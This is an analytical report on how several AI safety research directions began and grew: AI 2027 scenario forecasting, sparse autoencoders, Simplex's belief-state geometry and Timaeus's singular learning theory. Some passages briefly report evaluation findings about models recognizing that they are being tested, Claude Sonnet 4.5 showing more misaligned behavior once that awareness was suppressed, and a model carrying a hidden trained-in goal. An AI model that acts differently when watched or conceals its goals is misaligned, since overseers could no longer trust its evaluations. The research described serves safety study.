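Researchers had modeled the speed of AI progress, and Lifland had reviewed one such model, by Tom Davidson, but few had written detailed narratives tied to dated forecasts. Lifland told AXRP that the team saw no good scenarios that plausibly followed AI development all the way through. Under the grades used for other projects, detailed scenario forecasting could count as a new direction in early 2024, but Kokotajlo had started work on it about two and a half years before the fellowship.

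Astra mainly helped by bringing Lifland and Dean together with Kokotajlo. The initial cost was small. If both fellows took the charity's grant, they received $30,000 in total, not counting housing, meals and Kokotajlo's time. But most of the work came later, including nine months with Larsen on the team. Without Astra, Kokotajlo would probably still have written a sequel, but perhaps later and with other co-authors.

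The team kept working on the scenario and formed a nonprofit. Lifland and Dean describe themselves as co-founders, while Astral Codex Ten credits Kokotajlo with founding it to produce the sequel. Both can be true, but Constellation's version makes the organization look more like a product of the fellowship. No public account links the decision to continue to anything the team learned from the first draft. The founders may have continued because the draft was promising, or because Kokotajlo had always meant to finish the project.

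Astra therefore looks more like a program that helped an established author staff his research direction than one that started it. That help is still useful, and may be what an author with a good idea and no team needs most. But a funder can learn little from this case about how well Astra would find an idea that didn't already have an established author like Kokotajlo behind it.

This research direction has grown mostly inside the AI Futures Project. AI 2027 drew more attention than its authors expected, and they offered prizes for alternative scenarios. Two critics, Peter Johnson and a writer called titotal, found problems in the forecasts, which the team acknowledged. But Lifland was disappointed by how little high-quality work built on the scenario. Astra's mentors now include Lifland, Dean, Larsen and a fourth member of the AI Futures Project, so the fellowship can bring more people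 into this research.

### From project to organization

Constellation has a separate program for founders. In its earlier form, the Constellation Incubator lasted four months, with a possible extension, and accepted both early teams and individuals who had not settled on an idea. Constellation's *Programs* still describes it as providing four months of funding.

Its successor, the Founders Residency, is for organizations at a later stage. Constellation will host three to six teams from January 11 to July 2, 2027, and give them desks, advice, hiring help and introductions to funders who make grants of $250,000 or more. It will provide no money and take no equity, and it expects most teams to arrive with funding. Around the fourth month, it will review what has changed and what each organization needs next.

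Applicants to the residency need a plan they have tested with people who know the area, often through a fellowship. Constellation sends those still exploring to Astra, where a mentor can help them define a project. This gives fellows a clear next step if a project goes well, but it doesn't provide for those who finish with a promising draft and no funding. Lifland, Dean and Kokotajlo were roughly at that stage in April 2024, and the old incubator's terms would have suited them better than the residency's.

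## Sparse autoencoders: a direction that grew quickly and was later cut back

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, hoping to split that activity into parts a person can understand. Work on AI 2027 stayed mostly within the team that wrote it, but sparse autoencoders spread through much of interpretability research. They are also one of the few ideas linked to MATS with a public record that runs from the first small experiments to a decision to cut back.

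### Neurons that respond to unrelated things

As a language model reads text, each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. These are hard to interpret one neuron at a time because many neurons respond to several unrelated things. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata recalls a famous neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

In 2022, Anthropic researchers proposed that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by storing each concept as a direction, meaning a particular combination of neurons, and letting the directions overlap. They called this superposition. The overlap causes little confusion if only a few concepts are present at once. *Explaining "Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders"* gives the example of a model that outputs "prince" because its activations add up to 3 parts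 "young", 2 parts "royal" and half a part "male".

To recover the concepts, researchers need to find more directions than there are neurons, which many standard methods can't do. A sparse autoencoder can. It turns the activations x into a longer list of feature strengths f, then tries to rebuild x from f:

f = ReLU(Wx + b)

x̂ = Df

Loss = |x − x̂|² + λ × (f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts W, b and D to make the loss small. The first term of the loss measures how far the reconstruction x̂ is from x. The second is a penalty, weighted by λ, that pushes most feature strengths to zero. Each column of D is the direction of one feature. Researchers fix each column's length at 1, because otherwise training could lower the penalty by shrinking f and stretching D.

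In a small invented example, two neurons represent three concepts: legal language at (1, 0), French at (−0.5, 0.87) and cooking at (−0.5, −0.87). The first neuron's value changes whenever any of the three appears, so no single label fits it. The three directions are both the rows of W and the columns of D, b is zero, and λ is 0.1.

- An English contract contains legal language at strength 2, so x = (2, 0). Then Wx = (2, −1, −1) and f = (2, 0, 0). The reconstruction is exact, and the loss is 0.1 × 2 = 0.2.
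- Strengths of (3, 1, 1) would also rebuild x exactly, since equal amounts of the three directions cancel out. But the loss would be 0.1 × 5 = 0.5, so the penalty favors the simpler description.
- A French contract adds French at strength 1, so x = (1.5, 0.87). Now Wx is about (1.5, 0, −1.5) and f = (1.5, 0, 0). The autoencoder has missed the French entirely, and the loss is about 0.76 + 0.15 = 0.91. The right answer, (2, 1, 0), would have cost only 0.3, but this encoder can't compute it.

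The method therefore works best when features rarely occur together. The penalty also makes the strengths slightly too low. In the first case, a strength of 1.95 would give a loss of 0.0025 + 0.195 = 0.1975, slightly less than the loss at the correct strength of 2.

### The interim report of December 2022

Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge tried the method at Conjecture, an AI safety company, and published *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders* as an interim report in December 2022. Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, so they made artificial data with known ones. The features were random directions, twice as many as the data had dimensions, and each data point combined a few of them. Some features were more common than others, and some were likely to occur together. To score an autoencoder, they found the learned direction closest to each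 true feature and averaged the similarities.

The autoencoder recovered the true directions almost completely. This slightly surprised the researchers, who had thought it might rebuild the data well using the wrong directions. The result held across an almost tenfold range of penalties, and for autoencoders with up to eight times as many features as the data had. When the penalty was too low, however, an autoencoder could rebuild the data well and still get the directions wrong.

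The results on a small language model looked quite different from those on the artificial data, so the team could not tell whether it had found real features. It published anyway so that other people could start work sooner. *Minor sparse coding update*, by Sharkey, Braun and Millidge, reported further work from January and February 2023, in which the results on an even smaller language model looked much more like those on the artificial data.

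Conjecture's code was proprietary. *Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Toy Models* replicated the artificial-data experiment in 2023 and provided code that anyone could use. Sharkey answered questions during the work.

### The paper with a MATS author

In September 2023, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues moved to public language models in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*. They mainly studied Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, whose main activations have 512 and 1,024 dimensions. Training one autoencoder took less than an hour on a single graphics processor.

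They measured readability with a procedure that OpenAI researchers had developed:

1. Find passages of text where a feature is strongly active.
2. Show five of them to GPT-4 and ask it to describe what activates the feature.
3. Give the description to GPT-3.5 and have it predict the feature's strength at each word of other passages.
4. Calculate the correlation between the predicted and actual strengths. This is the feature's score.

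A feature for the letter W scored 0.55, one for legal terms scored 0.19, and one that GPT-4 described as actions by a subject or object scored −0.11. On average, the features scored well above single neurons, random directions, and directions found by principal component analysis and independent component analysis, two standard statistical methods. This advantage shrank in later layers and had almost disappeared by the last one.

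In the other main test, which concerned cause and effect, the model had to complete a sentence with the name of the person receiving something. Cunningham and colleagues edited its activations to match those for a sentence with a different name, and needed to change fewer autoencoder features than principal components to shift the model's predictions by the same amount. They also examined single features by hand, and found that removing one that responded to apostrophes mainly made the model less likely to predict an "s" next, as expected from words like "let's".

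The paper reports that the autoencoders lost some of the information in the model's activations. Replacing one layer's activations in Pythia-70M with an autoencoder's reconstruction raised the model's perplexity, roughly the number of words it is choosing between, from 25 to 40. The method worked less well on another part of the network, where many features never became active.

### Who supplied the idea

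Of the five authors, only Hoagy Cunningham lists MATS as an affiliation, and the acknowledgements credit MATS with having "greatly helped" him. Logan Riggs received funding from the Long-Term Future Fund and Robert Huben from Open Philanthropy. Aidan Ewart was at the Bristol AI Safety Centre, and three of the five also belonged to EleutherAI. The last author, Sharkey, was by then at Apollo Research. He mentored at MATS the following winter, but the acknowledgements don't name Cunningham's mentor.

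According to the paper, Sharkey's earlier report motivated the work, so the project's idea came from an established researcher. The idea predated that report. Neuroscientists had used sparse coding to study vision since the 1990s, and another group had applied a similar method to a language model in 2021.

Anthropic was pursuing the same idea. Trenton Bricken, who commented on the 2022 report, had reproduced its artificial-data result at Anthropic before the public replication appeared. Weeks after Cunningham and colleagues released their paper, Anthropic published a more detailed study of a one-layer model, training sparse autoencoders on 8 billion data points and extracting up to 131,000 features from 512 neurons. Anthropic described the smaller groups' work as independent of its own.

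A well-informed researcher would therefore have classed the MATS-supported project as a new result inside an existing, though very young, direction. MATS supported one member of the team, which had several other sources of money, and the direction would almost certainly have grown without MATS. The team showed that the method worked on models anyone could download, at a price almost anyone could afford. That probably brought in outsiders sooner than Anthropic's paper would have alone.

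### Growth, and the first doubts

Many people, including MATS fellows, began working on sparse autoencoders. Introducing a 2025 interview with Neel Nanda, Robert Wiblin said mechanistic interpretability had grown from a handful of researchers to hundreds in five years. Nanda's team at Google DeepMind spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and released a large set of them, called Gemma Scope, for the company's open models.

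Much of this work tried to rebuild activations more accurately with fewer active features, but it was hard to know how accurate the reconstructions needed to be. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, expressed the errors in terms of computing power. Inserting one of the best autoencoders of the time usually reduced a language model's performance to about that of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Nanda and Leo Gao, another interpretability researcher, broadly agreed, but Nanda guessed that the tool could still be useful.

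Readability scores then turned out to be weaker evidence than they had seemed. In January 2025, *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* reported broadly similar quality measures for trained models and models with random weights. A model with random weights has learned nothing, so these measures can't show that an autoencoder has found what a trained model learned.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, a 2026 conference paper, also made the artificial-data result look less general. It tested four newer designs on a different set of artificial data with known features. Three of them recovered only 7–9% of the true features while accounting for about 71% of the variation in the data. The 2022 report described the same failure when the penalty was too low. The two results don't strictly conflict, since the data and designs differed, but success on artificial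 data depends on how researchers create the data.

### Tests against simpler tools

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni and Engels, February 2025) tested whether autoencoder features make better probes. A probe is a simple classifier that reads a model's activations to detect something, such as the topic of a text. The ordinary kind, a linear probe, takes a weighted sum of the activations and learns the weights from labeled examples. Kantamneni and Engels chose conditions in which readable features might help, such as scarce data, wrong labels and test data unlike the training data. The autoencoder probes did not consistently beat the baselines.

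*Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* describes a pattern in two researchers' work. They wanted autoencoders to outperform simpler methods, and they would get a promising result. Then they would look hard for a strong simple method to compare it with, and the advantage would disappear.

Google DeepMind published its own negative results in March 2025. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained probes on about 4,000 examples to recognize harmful requests to a chat model. They tested the probes on 3,850 examples from other sources, including jailbreaks absent from the training data and harmless requests that looked harmful. They had expected a probe built on a few clean features to be more accurate on these examples than one that could use every number in the activations.

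| Probe | Result |
|---|---|
| Ordinary linear probe | Nearly perfect, including on the unfamiliar examples |
| One autoencoder feature | Could not fit even the training examples |
| About 20 autoencoder features | Did well on familiar kinds of example, clearly worse on unfamiliar ones |
| Linear probe on the autoencoder's reconstruction | Clearly worse than the ordinary probe on unfamiliar examples |

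The last row suggests that the autoencoder was losing information the task needed. Further training on chat data closed only about half of the gap. Smith and colleagues noted that the model may not represent harmful intent as a single concept, in which case the autoencoder could be working as intended. Either way, the linear probe is the better tool for a developer who wants to catch harmful requests.

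The team deprioritized basic research on autoencoders, though the probing result alone would not have been enough to justify that decision. Other groups had also got poor results when they used autoencoders to remove knowledge from models or steer their behavior, and the team thought a real breakthrough should have produced convincing wins more easily.

### Two laboratories change their strategies

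In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Nanda, Engels and six colleagues explained a broader change at Google DeepMind. The interpretability team had given up complete reverse-engineering of neural networks as its guiding goal. It would now start from problems that matter for safety, try simple methods before complicated ones, and measure progress on "proxy tasks", which are practical tests, run on current models, that stand in for the real goal.

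Autoencoders were one of its main case studies. The team felt that in the first six months after Anthropic's 2023 paper, it had learned little about whether autoencoders could make any activation readable. It had improved reconstruction without knowing how useful any given improvement was, and now regarded this as a significant tactical error.

One of its examples came from Anthropic, where tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had found no misaligned behavior, partly because the model often recognized that it was being tested. When Jack Lindsey's team suppressed this awareness with a steering vector, the rate of misaligned behavior rose to about 8%. The best vector came from a single pair of contrasting prompts. Autoencoders did no better, although DeepMind's researchers in 2024 would have expected them to help with this sort of problem.

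Anthropic's interpretability team announced a similar shift a year later. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, wrote that the team had historically tried to understand models fully by breaking them down into readable components. Over the previous year it had moved toward work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so reading their output reveals less about it. Another is that Anthropic needs to investigate incidents in which its models have misbehaved, and those investigations often depend on what the model was "thinking".

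Anthropic therefore changed direction more because interpretability had new and urgent uses than because an experiment had failed. One of the newer tools still has the basic design of an autoencoder. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe an activation in ordinary text and another to rebuild the activation from the description. Anthropic used the tool to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found cases where the model internally represented its situation as a test but its output did not mention this. Kantamneni, one of the paper's three lead authors, had earlier helped show the limits of sparse autoencoders.

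### What defenders point to

The negative results mostly concern tasks where researchers already know what they are looking for and have labeled examples of it. An autoencoder needs no labels, so it is suited to finding things nobody thought to look for. Google DeepMind still calls autoencoders powerful for this purpose, and one of its examples is a MATS project. While studying why models make things up, Javier Ferrando and Oscar Obeso found some features that were active for people or things the model could recall facts about, and others that were active for those it couldn't. Strengthening these features could make a model invent an answer instead of declining to answer, or refuse a simple question it could have answered.

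Researchers have also used autoencoders to uncover a hidden goal that other researchers had trained into a model. Smith and colleagues used them to find a flaw in their own data, where harmful and harmless prompts differed in formatting, such as whether they ended in brackets. Fixing the flaw before the main comparison slightly favored the linear probes, which might otherwise have relied on it. But Kantamneni and Engels found that simpler methods could spot such flaws about as well, so the advantage of autoencoders is uncertain even for this use.

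People still build on sparse autoencoders. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (June 2026) called them a valuable tool and presented a new version by Anthropic fellows that averages over whole turns of a conversation. The October 2026 issue featured a fellow's improvement to a different tool, the Jacobian lens, which reads out the concepts a model represents partway through its processing.

A more radical criticism is that the original problem was partly a mistake. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that researchers misread the classic evidence for superposition and that people can now understand most neurons directly. He says ordinary design improvements made 99–100% of the neurons in an image model's last layer easy to interpret, up from almost none. He calls his view a working hypothesis, and The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research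 that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* shows how contested it is. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) found Goodfire's work well reasoned but noted that nobody outside the leading laboratories knows whether it applies to those laboratories' private models.

If Cammarata is even partly right, the early projects were unlikely to discover it, because they assumed superposition and looked for the best way to undo it. They did compare their features with single neurons, but in small models and with the readability scores that later proved unreliable.

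### Could a practical test have come first?

The early projects showed that the method took little compute and found features people could interpret. But Cunningham and colleagues compared autoencoders only with other ways of decomposing activations, so the projects did not show that these features would work better than simpler tools on practical tasks.

A test is more informative when a useless method is less likely to pass it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone in 2023 thought autoencoders had a 50% chance of becoming broadly useful, and that readable features would appear 90% of the time if they were useful and 70% if not. Finding such features would raise the chance only to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.35), or about 56%. If a useful method would beat a linear probe 60% of the time and a useless one 15%, a win would raise the chance from 50% to 80% and a loss would lower it to 32%.

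A fellow could have run such a comparison in ten weeks. Pythia-70M was too weak to recognize harmful requests in any interesting way, but it could probably have distinguished topics or languages. The fellow would have trained one probe on the activations and another on the autoencoder's features, using the same labeled examples, and tested both on text from a different source. The autoencoders took hours to train and linear probes need little compute, so most of the time would have gone into choosing tasks and making the comparison fair. DeepMind's team now tries to find out within two weeks whether a direction is working.

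A rushed version of the SAE probing work could easily have given the wrong answer. Kantamneni and Engels published early results a few months before their paper, and the later results were substantially more negative, according to *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*. A fellow who had to give a symposium talk in week ten might have stopped at the encouraging early results.

Supporters could also reasonably have disputed a negative result, arguing that better versions would win because the first autoencoders were crude and the models tiny. Even in 2025, with much better autoencoders, Smith and colleagues found it extremely hard to tell fixable problems from fundamental ones. A probing test would also have missed the method's best use, because nobody had planned to make Ferrando and Obeso's discovery.

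Google DeepMind concedes that strict time limits may prevent some breakthroughs, and its researchers disagree about how much undirected work to support. One commenter on its post objected that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted the uses of their theories. That is a good argument for letting some people keep working on an idea after it fails an early test, but a weaker one for putting much of a field on the idea before anyone has tested it. If sparse autoencoders had lost to linear probes in late 2023, research on them should still have continued, but mentors would have had a reason to assign the next few fellows to harder practical tests instead of better reconstructions.

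## Simplex and Timaeus: ideas brought from physics and mathematics

Simplex and Timaeus, two research organizations co-founded by MATS alumni, each started with an existing theory from outside AI safety and asked what it predicts about neural networks. Simplex uses computational mechanics, a field of physics that studies the limits of prediction. Timaeus uses singular learning theory, which applies geometry to statistics. With sparse autoencoders, by contrast, researchers adopted the method first and argued later about what the features meant.

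### Computational mechanics

Paul Riechers, who founded Simplex with Adam Shai, said in episode 36 of the AXRP podcast (Filan, 2024) that computational mechanics grew out of chaos theory and information theory. Its central question is what an observer must remember about the past to predict the future as well as possible. If two pasts lead to the same predictions about everything that follows, the observer can treat them as one.

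The theory often uses hidden Markov models. Such a model has several hidden states and emits a symbol each time it moves from one state to the next. An observer sees the symbols but not the states, so the best they can do is hold a probability for each state and update it with every symbol. In one simple process with three states:

- State A always emits 0 and moves to B.
- State B always emits 1 and moves to C.
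- State C emits 0 or 1 with equal probability and moves back to A.

The output repeats the pattern 0, 1, random digit. Let η be the observer's belief, written as a row of probabilities. Let T⁽ˣ⁾ be the table of chances that the process, starting from each state, emits symbol x and moves to each other state. After seeing x, the new belief is:

η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (sum of the entries of ηT⁽ˣ⁾)

Suppose the observer knows how the process works but not where it is, so η = (1/3, 1/3, 1/3).

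- The observer sees a 1. It came from B with probability 1/3 × 1 = 1/3, which leaves the process in C, or from C with probability 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6, which leaves it in A. Dividing by the total of 1/2 gives η = (1/3, 0, 2/3).
- The observer sees another 1. State A can't emit a 1, so the process must have been in C and is now in A. The belief is (1, 0, 0), and from then on the observer always knows the state.
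- If the second symbol had been 0 instead, the belief would have been (1/2, 1/2, 0), and the observer would still be uncertain.

Two different beliefs can give the same prediction for the next digit. After 01, the process is certainly in C, so the next digit is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The odds are the same after 10. But the digit after that is certain to be 0 in the first case and has a 75% chance of being 1 in the second. An observer who remembered only the odds for the next digit would therefore predict later ones badly.

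### The fractal in the transformer

*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, learns to track such beliefs when trained only to predict the next symbol. A belief about three states can be drawn as a point in a triangle whose corners each stand for certainty about one state. For a process called Mess3, which has three states and three symbols, the beliefs an ideal observer can reach form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales. The researchers could calculate this shape before training any network.

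They trained a four-layer transformer on the symbols alone. Its residual stream, the running list of numbers that each layer reads and adds to, had 64 entries. For every input they recorded these activations, a, and calculated the ideal belief, b. They then used linear regression to find the W and c that best fitted:

b ≈ Wa + c

The result closely matched the predicted fractal. The fractal emerged gradually during training, and it was still there when the researchers fitted the regression on 20% of the inputs and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled the beliefs so that each was paired with the wrong input, the regression put every point at the center of the triangle, so the method doesn't find fractals in just any large set of numbers.

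Mess3 is an imperfect test, however, because the ideal beliefs can be calculated directly from the probabilities of the next symbol. A network that represented only those probabilities would look the same to a linear regression. A second process, which emits two random bits and then a third that depends on whether they match, gives better evidence because many of its 36 possible beliefs imply the same odds for the next symbol. Distances between the network's representations closely followed distances between the ideal beliefs (R² = 0.95, where 1 would be a perfect fit) and followed distances between next-symbol predictions much less closely (0.31). The pattern appeared only when the researchers combined the activations of all the layers.

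Riechers told Mahalingam (2025), in *Understanding intelligence*, that he and Shai had "tried the smallest possible thing we could". It was a well-designed exploratory probe because the network was tiny and a wrong theory would have had little chance of predicting such an intricate shape. The earliest experiments on sparse autoencoders had no comparable prediction for real language models, so almost any readable feature could count as a success. But the probe took so little work only because physicists had already spent decades on the theory.

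Shai and colleagues studied processes with only three to five states and two or three symbols, whereas a modern language model has more than 50,000 symbols. They had also not yet tested whether the network used the beliefs it represented.

### What MATS added to Simplex

Riechers had done his PhD in the group of Jim Crutchfield, a leading figure in computational mechanics. Shai, an experimental neuroscientist who trained rats, had come across the theory about eight years earlier but never found a way to use it. They told Filan that they had both at first doubted that it applied to transformers, which don't pass a single memory forward from one symbol to the next.

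Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, who later co-wrote the paper and listed Timaeus among his affiliations, persuaded them to try. He contacted Riechers unexpectedly and told him that computational mechanics was the answer to AI safety. Riechers thought he sounded like "a crazy person", but they kept talking. By about autumn 2023, Riechers and Shai were discussing the idea with Gietelink Oldenziel and Sarah Marzen, another specialist in computational mechanics.

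Riechers joined MATS at the start of 2024, after this work had started. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, the forum post that preceded the paper, credits a Lightspeed Grant for the initial funding. Shai then continued as an affiliate of PIBBSS, another AI safety program. The people in interpretability who pointed Riechers to MATS thought it might be too junior for him, but he found it useful to be around people who understood machine learning, which was not his strength. His MATS alumni entry, *Paul Reichers*, credits him with founding Simplex but lists no mentor or stream.

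The idea therefore came from an outside researcher's suggestion and the fellow's discipline. Hardly anyone was applying computational mechanics to transformers, so this was a new direction. But the project had a grant and a team before MATS was involved, and it would probably have gone ahead without the program. MATS may have helped Riechers work faster and meet more people in the field.

Riechers told Filan that he and Shai began to consider starting an organization because the research was going well. The April 2024 forum post also announced that they had funding to start one. Later that year, Simplex asked for money to hire four researchers for a year. It already had a seed donation from the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund and $30,000 in commitments from another funder's early grants. Riechers turned down a tenure-track post in physics. By July 2025, the Astera Institute was funding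 the group's expansion.

Other people could also test the idea quickly. In June 2024, eight teams worked on it at a hackathon that Simplex ran with PIBBSS and Apart. One team found belief geometry in recurrent networks, a design older than the transformer. A participant also built a transformer by hand that solved the two-random-bits process perfectly without representing the beliefs linearly. The theory alone therefore does not guarantee the linear pattern, though training tends to produce it.

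### From invented processes to language models

Much of Simplex's work in 2025 explained how its first result was possible. A transformer looks back at all earlier symbols in parallel, so it can't update a belief one symbol at a time as an ideal observer would. The group worked out the best belief a network could form by adding up a contribution from each earlier position, which gave a different fractal from the ideal observer's. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) reports a similar shape partway through the network, after the step that looks back and before the step that turns the sum into the full belief.

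Simplex (2025) also used the theory to predict how a model adapts to a prompt. Suppose a model has learned about 29 coins, whose chances of heads run evenly from 1/30 to 29/30, and then sees flips of a fair one. Before the first flip it should give heads a 50% chance, which is exactly right. If the first flip is heads, coins biased toward heads become more likely, and the calculation is:

Chance of heads next = average of p² / average of p = 0.328 / 0.5 ≈ 66%

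The average penalty for predicting a fair coin this way is about 1.07 bits, compared with 1 bit before any flips. The ideal observer gets worse before it gets better, and Simplex's trained networks did the same. Another project found that networks sometimes represent beliefs in a form borrowed from quantum theory when this takes far fewer numbers than ordinary probabilities. (The networks still run on ordinary computers.)

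None of this dealt with the problem of scale. Shai and colleagues had acknowledged in 2024 that a complete belief about natural language would need more dimensions than the residual stream has. In their 2026 paper *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) offered a possible answer, which is that networks might split the world into parts and track each separately. They combined five hidden processes, each with a three-dimensional state, into one stream of symbols:

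- One joint belief about all five needs 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions.
- Five separate beliefs need 5 × (3 − 1) = 10.

After training, 11 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's activations. A joint representation would have needed 135 to do the same. For 20 parts with three states each, a joint representation would take about 3.5 billion dimensions in total, compared with 40 for separate ones, so a large model would be under strong pressure to represent the parts separately. But separate beliefs lose information when the parts remain linked after the observer has seen the symbols. When the researchers added noise that created such links, networks still learned the separate representation first and added dimensions later.

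In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) moved to models that other people had trained on ordinary data. They gave six open models of up to 9 billion parameters 20,000-letter sequences from 40 hidden Markov models, most of them invented for the study. Linear probes recovered the ideal beliefs with a peak R² between 0.83 and 0.99. Replacing the part of the activations that held the belief with an unrelated belief made predictions much worse, which suggests that the models were using that belief.

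This is much stronger evidence than the original experiment provided, but it doesn't show that models track beliefs this way when they read English. The prompts contained only the letters F, Q and V, and the team had selected processes that the models could predict well. The models' output was also less impressive than their activations. For a typical process, the main model tested predicted about as accurately as a simple rule that uses only the last three to five letters.

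Ordinary text is harder because nobody knows its hidden states. In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, Levinson (2026) grouped autoencoder features from Google's Gemma-2-9B and looked for groups whose activity formed a triangle or its higher-dimensional equivalent. He then tested whether a position inside the shape predicted the next word better than the group's best single feature did. Five of the 13 candidate groups passed at least one version of this test, and none of the three random groups did. Only one of the five, apparently related to grammatical person, also did well when he used it to steer the model's writing. Levinson, who received a scholarship from Simplex, calls the evidence preliminary.

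Riechers and Shai now mentor at MATS, where they invite fellows to lead a project of their choice that builds on belief-state geometry (MATS, *Paul Riechers, Adam Shai*). The study by Balcells and colleagues has three lead authors, one of whom lists MATS as an affiliation. MATS may therefore have helped this direction more by supplying researchers after 2024 than it did at the start.

### Singular learning theory

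Simplex uses the data to predict what a network should represent, while Timaeus studies how much the network's weights could change without making the network perform worse.

Many parameter settings of a neural network can produce exactly the same behavior, whereas classical statistics often assumes that each setting gives a different model. The mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed singular learning theory for such cases. Its main quantity is the learning coefficient, and *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau et al., 2023) introduced a version for the area around one trained network.

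Let w* be the trained parameters and L the loss, the measure of error that training reduces. Let V(ε) be the volume of nearby parameter settings whose loss is less than ε above that of w*. As ε shrinks toward zero:

V(ε) ≈ c × ε^λ × (log 1/ε)^(m − 1)

The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient, or LLC. The constants c and m matter much less, and the logarithm disappears when m is 1.

A network with only two parameters, u and v, shows what λ measures:

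- If the extra loss is u² + v², the good settings fill a disc of area πε, so λ = 1. Making ε 100 times smaller makes the area 100 times smaller.
- If the extra loss is (u + v)², raising u and lowering v by the same amount changes nothing. The good settings form a strip whose width is proportional to √ε, so λ = 1/2. Making ε 100 times smaller makes the area only 10 times smaller.

The second network has two parameters but behaves as if it had one. A low LLC means a solution is simple in this sense, since the data determine few of its parameters.

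Watanabe's theory also describes a trade-off between simplicity and accuracy. For a learner that follows Bayes' rule and has seen n data points, the solution with the lowest value of the following quantity is favored:

F ≈ nL + λ log n

In an invented example, a simple solution has a loss of 0.50 and an LLC of 10, and a complex one has a loss of 0.49 and an LLC of 30. With 1,000 data points, F is about 569 for the simple solution and 697 for the complex one, so the learner favors the simple one. With 100,000 data points, F is about 50,115 for the simple solution and 49,345 for the complex one, so the learner favors the complex one. The switch happens at roughly 19,800 data points.

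This suggests that a network might also learn in stages, moving suddenly from simpler solutions to more complex ones. If so, developers who tracked the LLC during training might notice something new forming inside a model even when its loss was falling smoothly. But developers don't train networks by applying Bayes' rule, and researchers don't yet know how far the theory applies to ordinary training.

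### How Timaeus began

Jesse Hoogland, Timaeus's executive director, has a master's degree in theoretical physics and previously co-founded a health technology startup. According to MATS's *Jesse Hoogland*, he was a fellow in Evan Hubinger's stream on deceptive AI in Winter 2022–23. Apollo's founder was in the same cohort and had the same mentor. During the fellowship, Hoogland became interested in how AI systems develop during training. He then helped organize two conferences that produced a research agenda called developmental interpretability, which studies how structure forms inside a network as it learns.

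Timaeus had been in planning since June 2023 and announced itself in late October. Its research director was Daniel Murfet, a mathematician at the University of Melbourne and an expert in the theory. Hubinger became an adviser.

The theory came from Watanabe and the expertise largely from Murfet, neither of whom was Hoogland's mentor. Mathematicians had already pointed out that neural networks are singular, but using this to study training for alignment was new enough to count as a new direction. Hoogland calls MATS the turning point that set him up to become a safety researcher. That is good evidence of its effect on his career, and the timing suggests that MATS also gave him room to develop an interest outside his stream's topic. The conferences probably helped the idea itself more, because they brought the mathematicians and the alignment researchers together.

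Within a few months, Timaeus released a software package so that others could use its methods. It later had enough funding to advertise several research and engineering jobs starting in April 2025, at salaries of $70,000 to $140,000.

### Looking for stages in training

*Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland et al., 2024) describes estimating the LLC repeatedly while small transformers trained. The team treated each plateau in the LLC curve as a boundary between two stages. In a language model, the stages coincided with significant changes in the network's structure and behavior.

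Finding stages in a curve is easier than showing that something distinct happened at each boundary between them. A commenter on Timaeus's launch post complained that people often say "phase transition" when they have only seen an S-shaped loss curve, and argued that a claim about the mechanism needs separate evidence.

*Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) reports evidence of that kind from the University of California, Los Angeles. It examines how Pythia-1B, a billion-parameter language model, learned to close nested brackets correctly, using all 154 of the model's released training checkpoints. Pythia-1B learned the task gradually and only partly, reaching 59.5% accuracy with four types of bracket.

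The researchers first changed or removed components of the model to see which ones affected its predictions. Separately, they measured how steeply the loss rose around each of the model's 144 components at every checkpoint. If this steepness reflects what a component does, the two measures should change at the same times. The match was moderate, with a median correlation of 0.51 between adjacent checkpoints.

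This result is only partly encouraging for Timaeus. Most of the correlation came from a trend shared across the whole model, so it is better evidence of when the model was changing than of which part was changing. The 0.51 figure is also for the Fisher information, a standard measure of steepness that researchers used long before the LLC. A count of tightly constrained directions, which is closer to the LLC, was more specific to individual components, but it didn't track the growth of a bracket-matching component that had already formed.

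Ji and colleagues also questioned the usual way of estimating the LLC in large models. Nobody can measure a volume in a billion dimensions, so researchers move the parameters around at random near their trained values and record how much the loss rises on average. With the usual settings, each weight in Pythia-1B moved by several times its own size and the model's predictions changed, so the samples no longer described the trained model. Keeping the weights closer to their trained values avoided this, but then the estimate reflected little except that restriction.

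Murfet and his colleagues had reported that they scaled their main techniques to models with billions of parameters in 2024, and that this removed their main concerns about scaling. The two positions are compatible in a narrow sense, because Timaeus showed that the calculations can run on large models, whereas Ji and colleagues asked whether the resulting number still has its theoretical meaning. That question matters more to anyone who wants to rely on the LLC.

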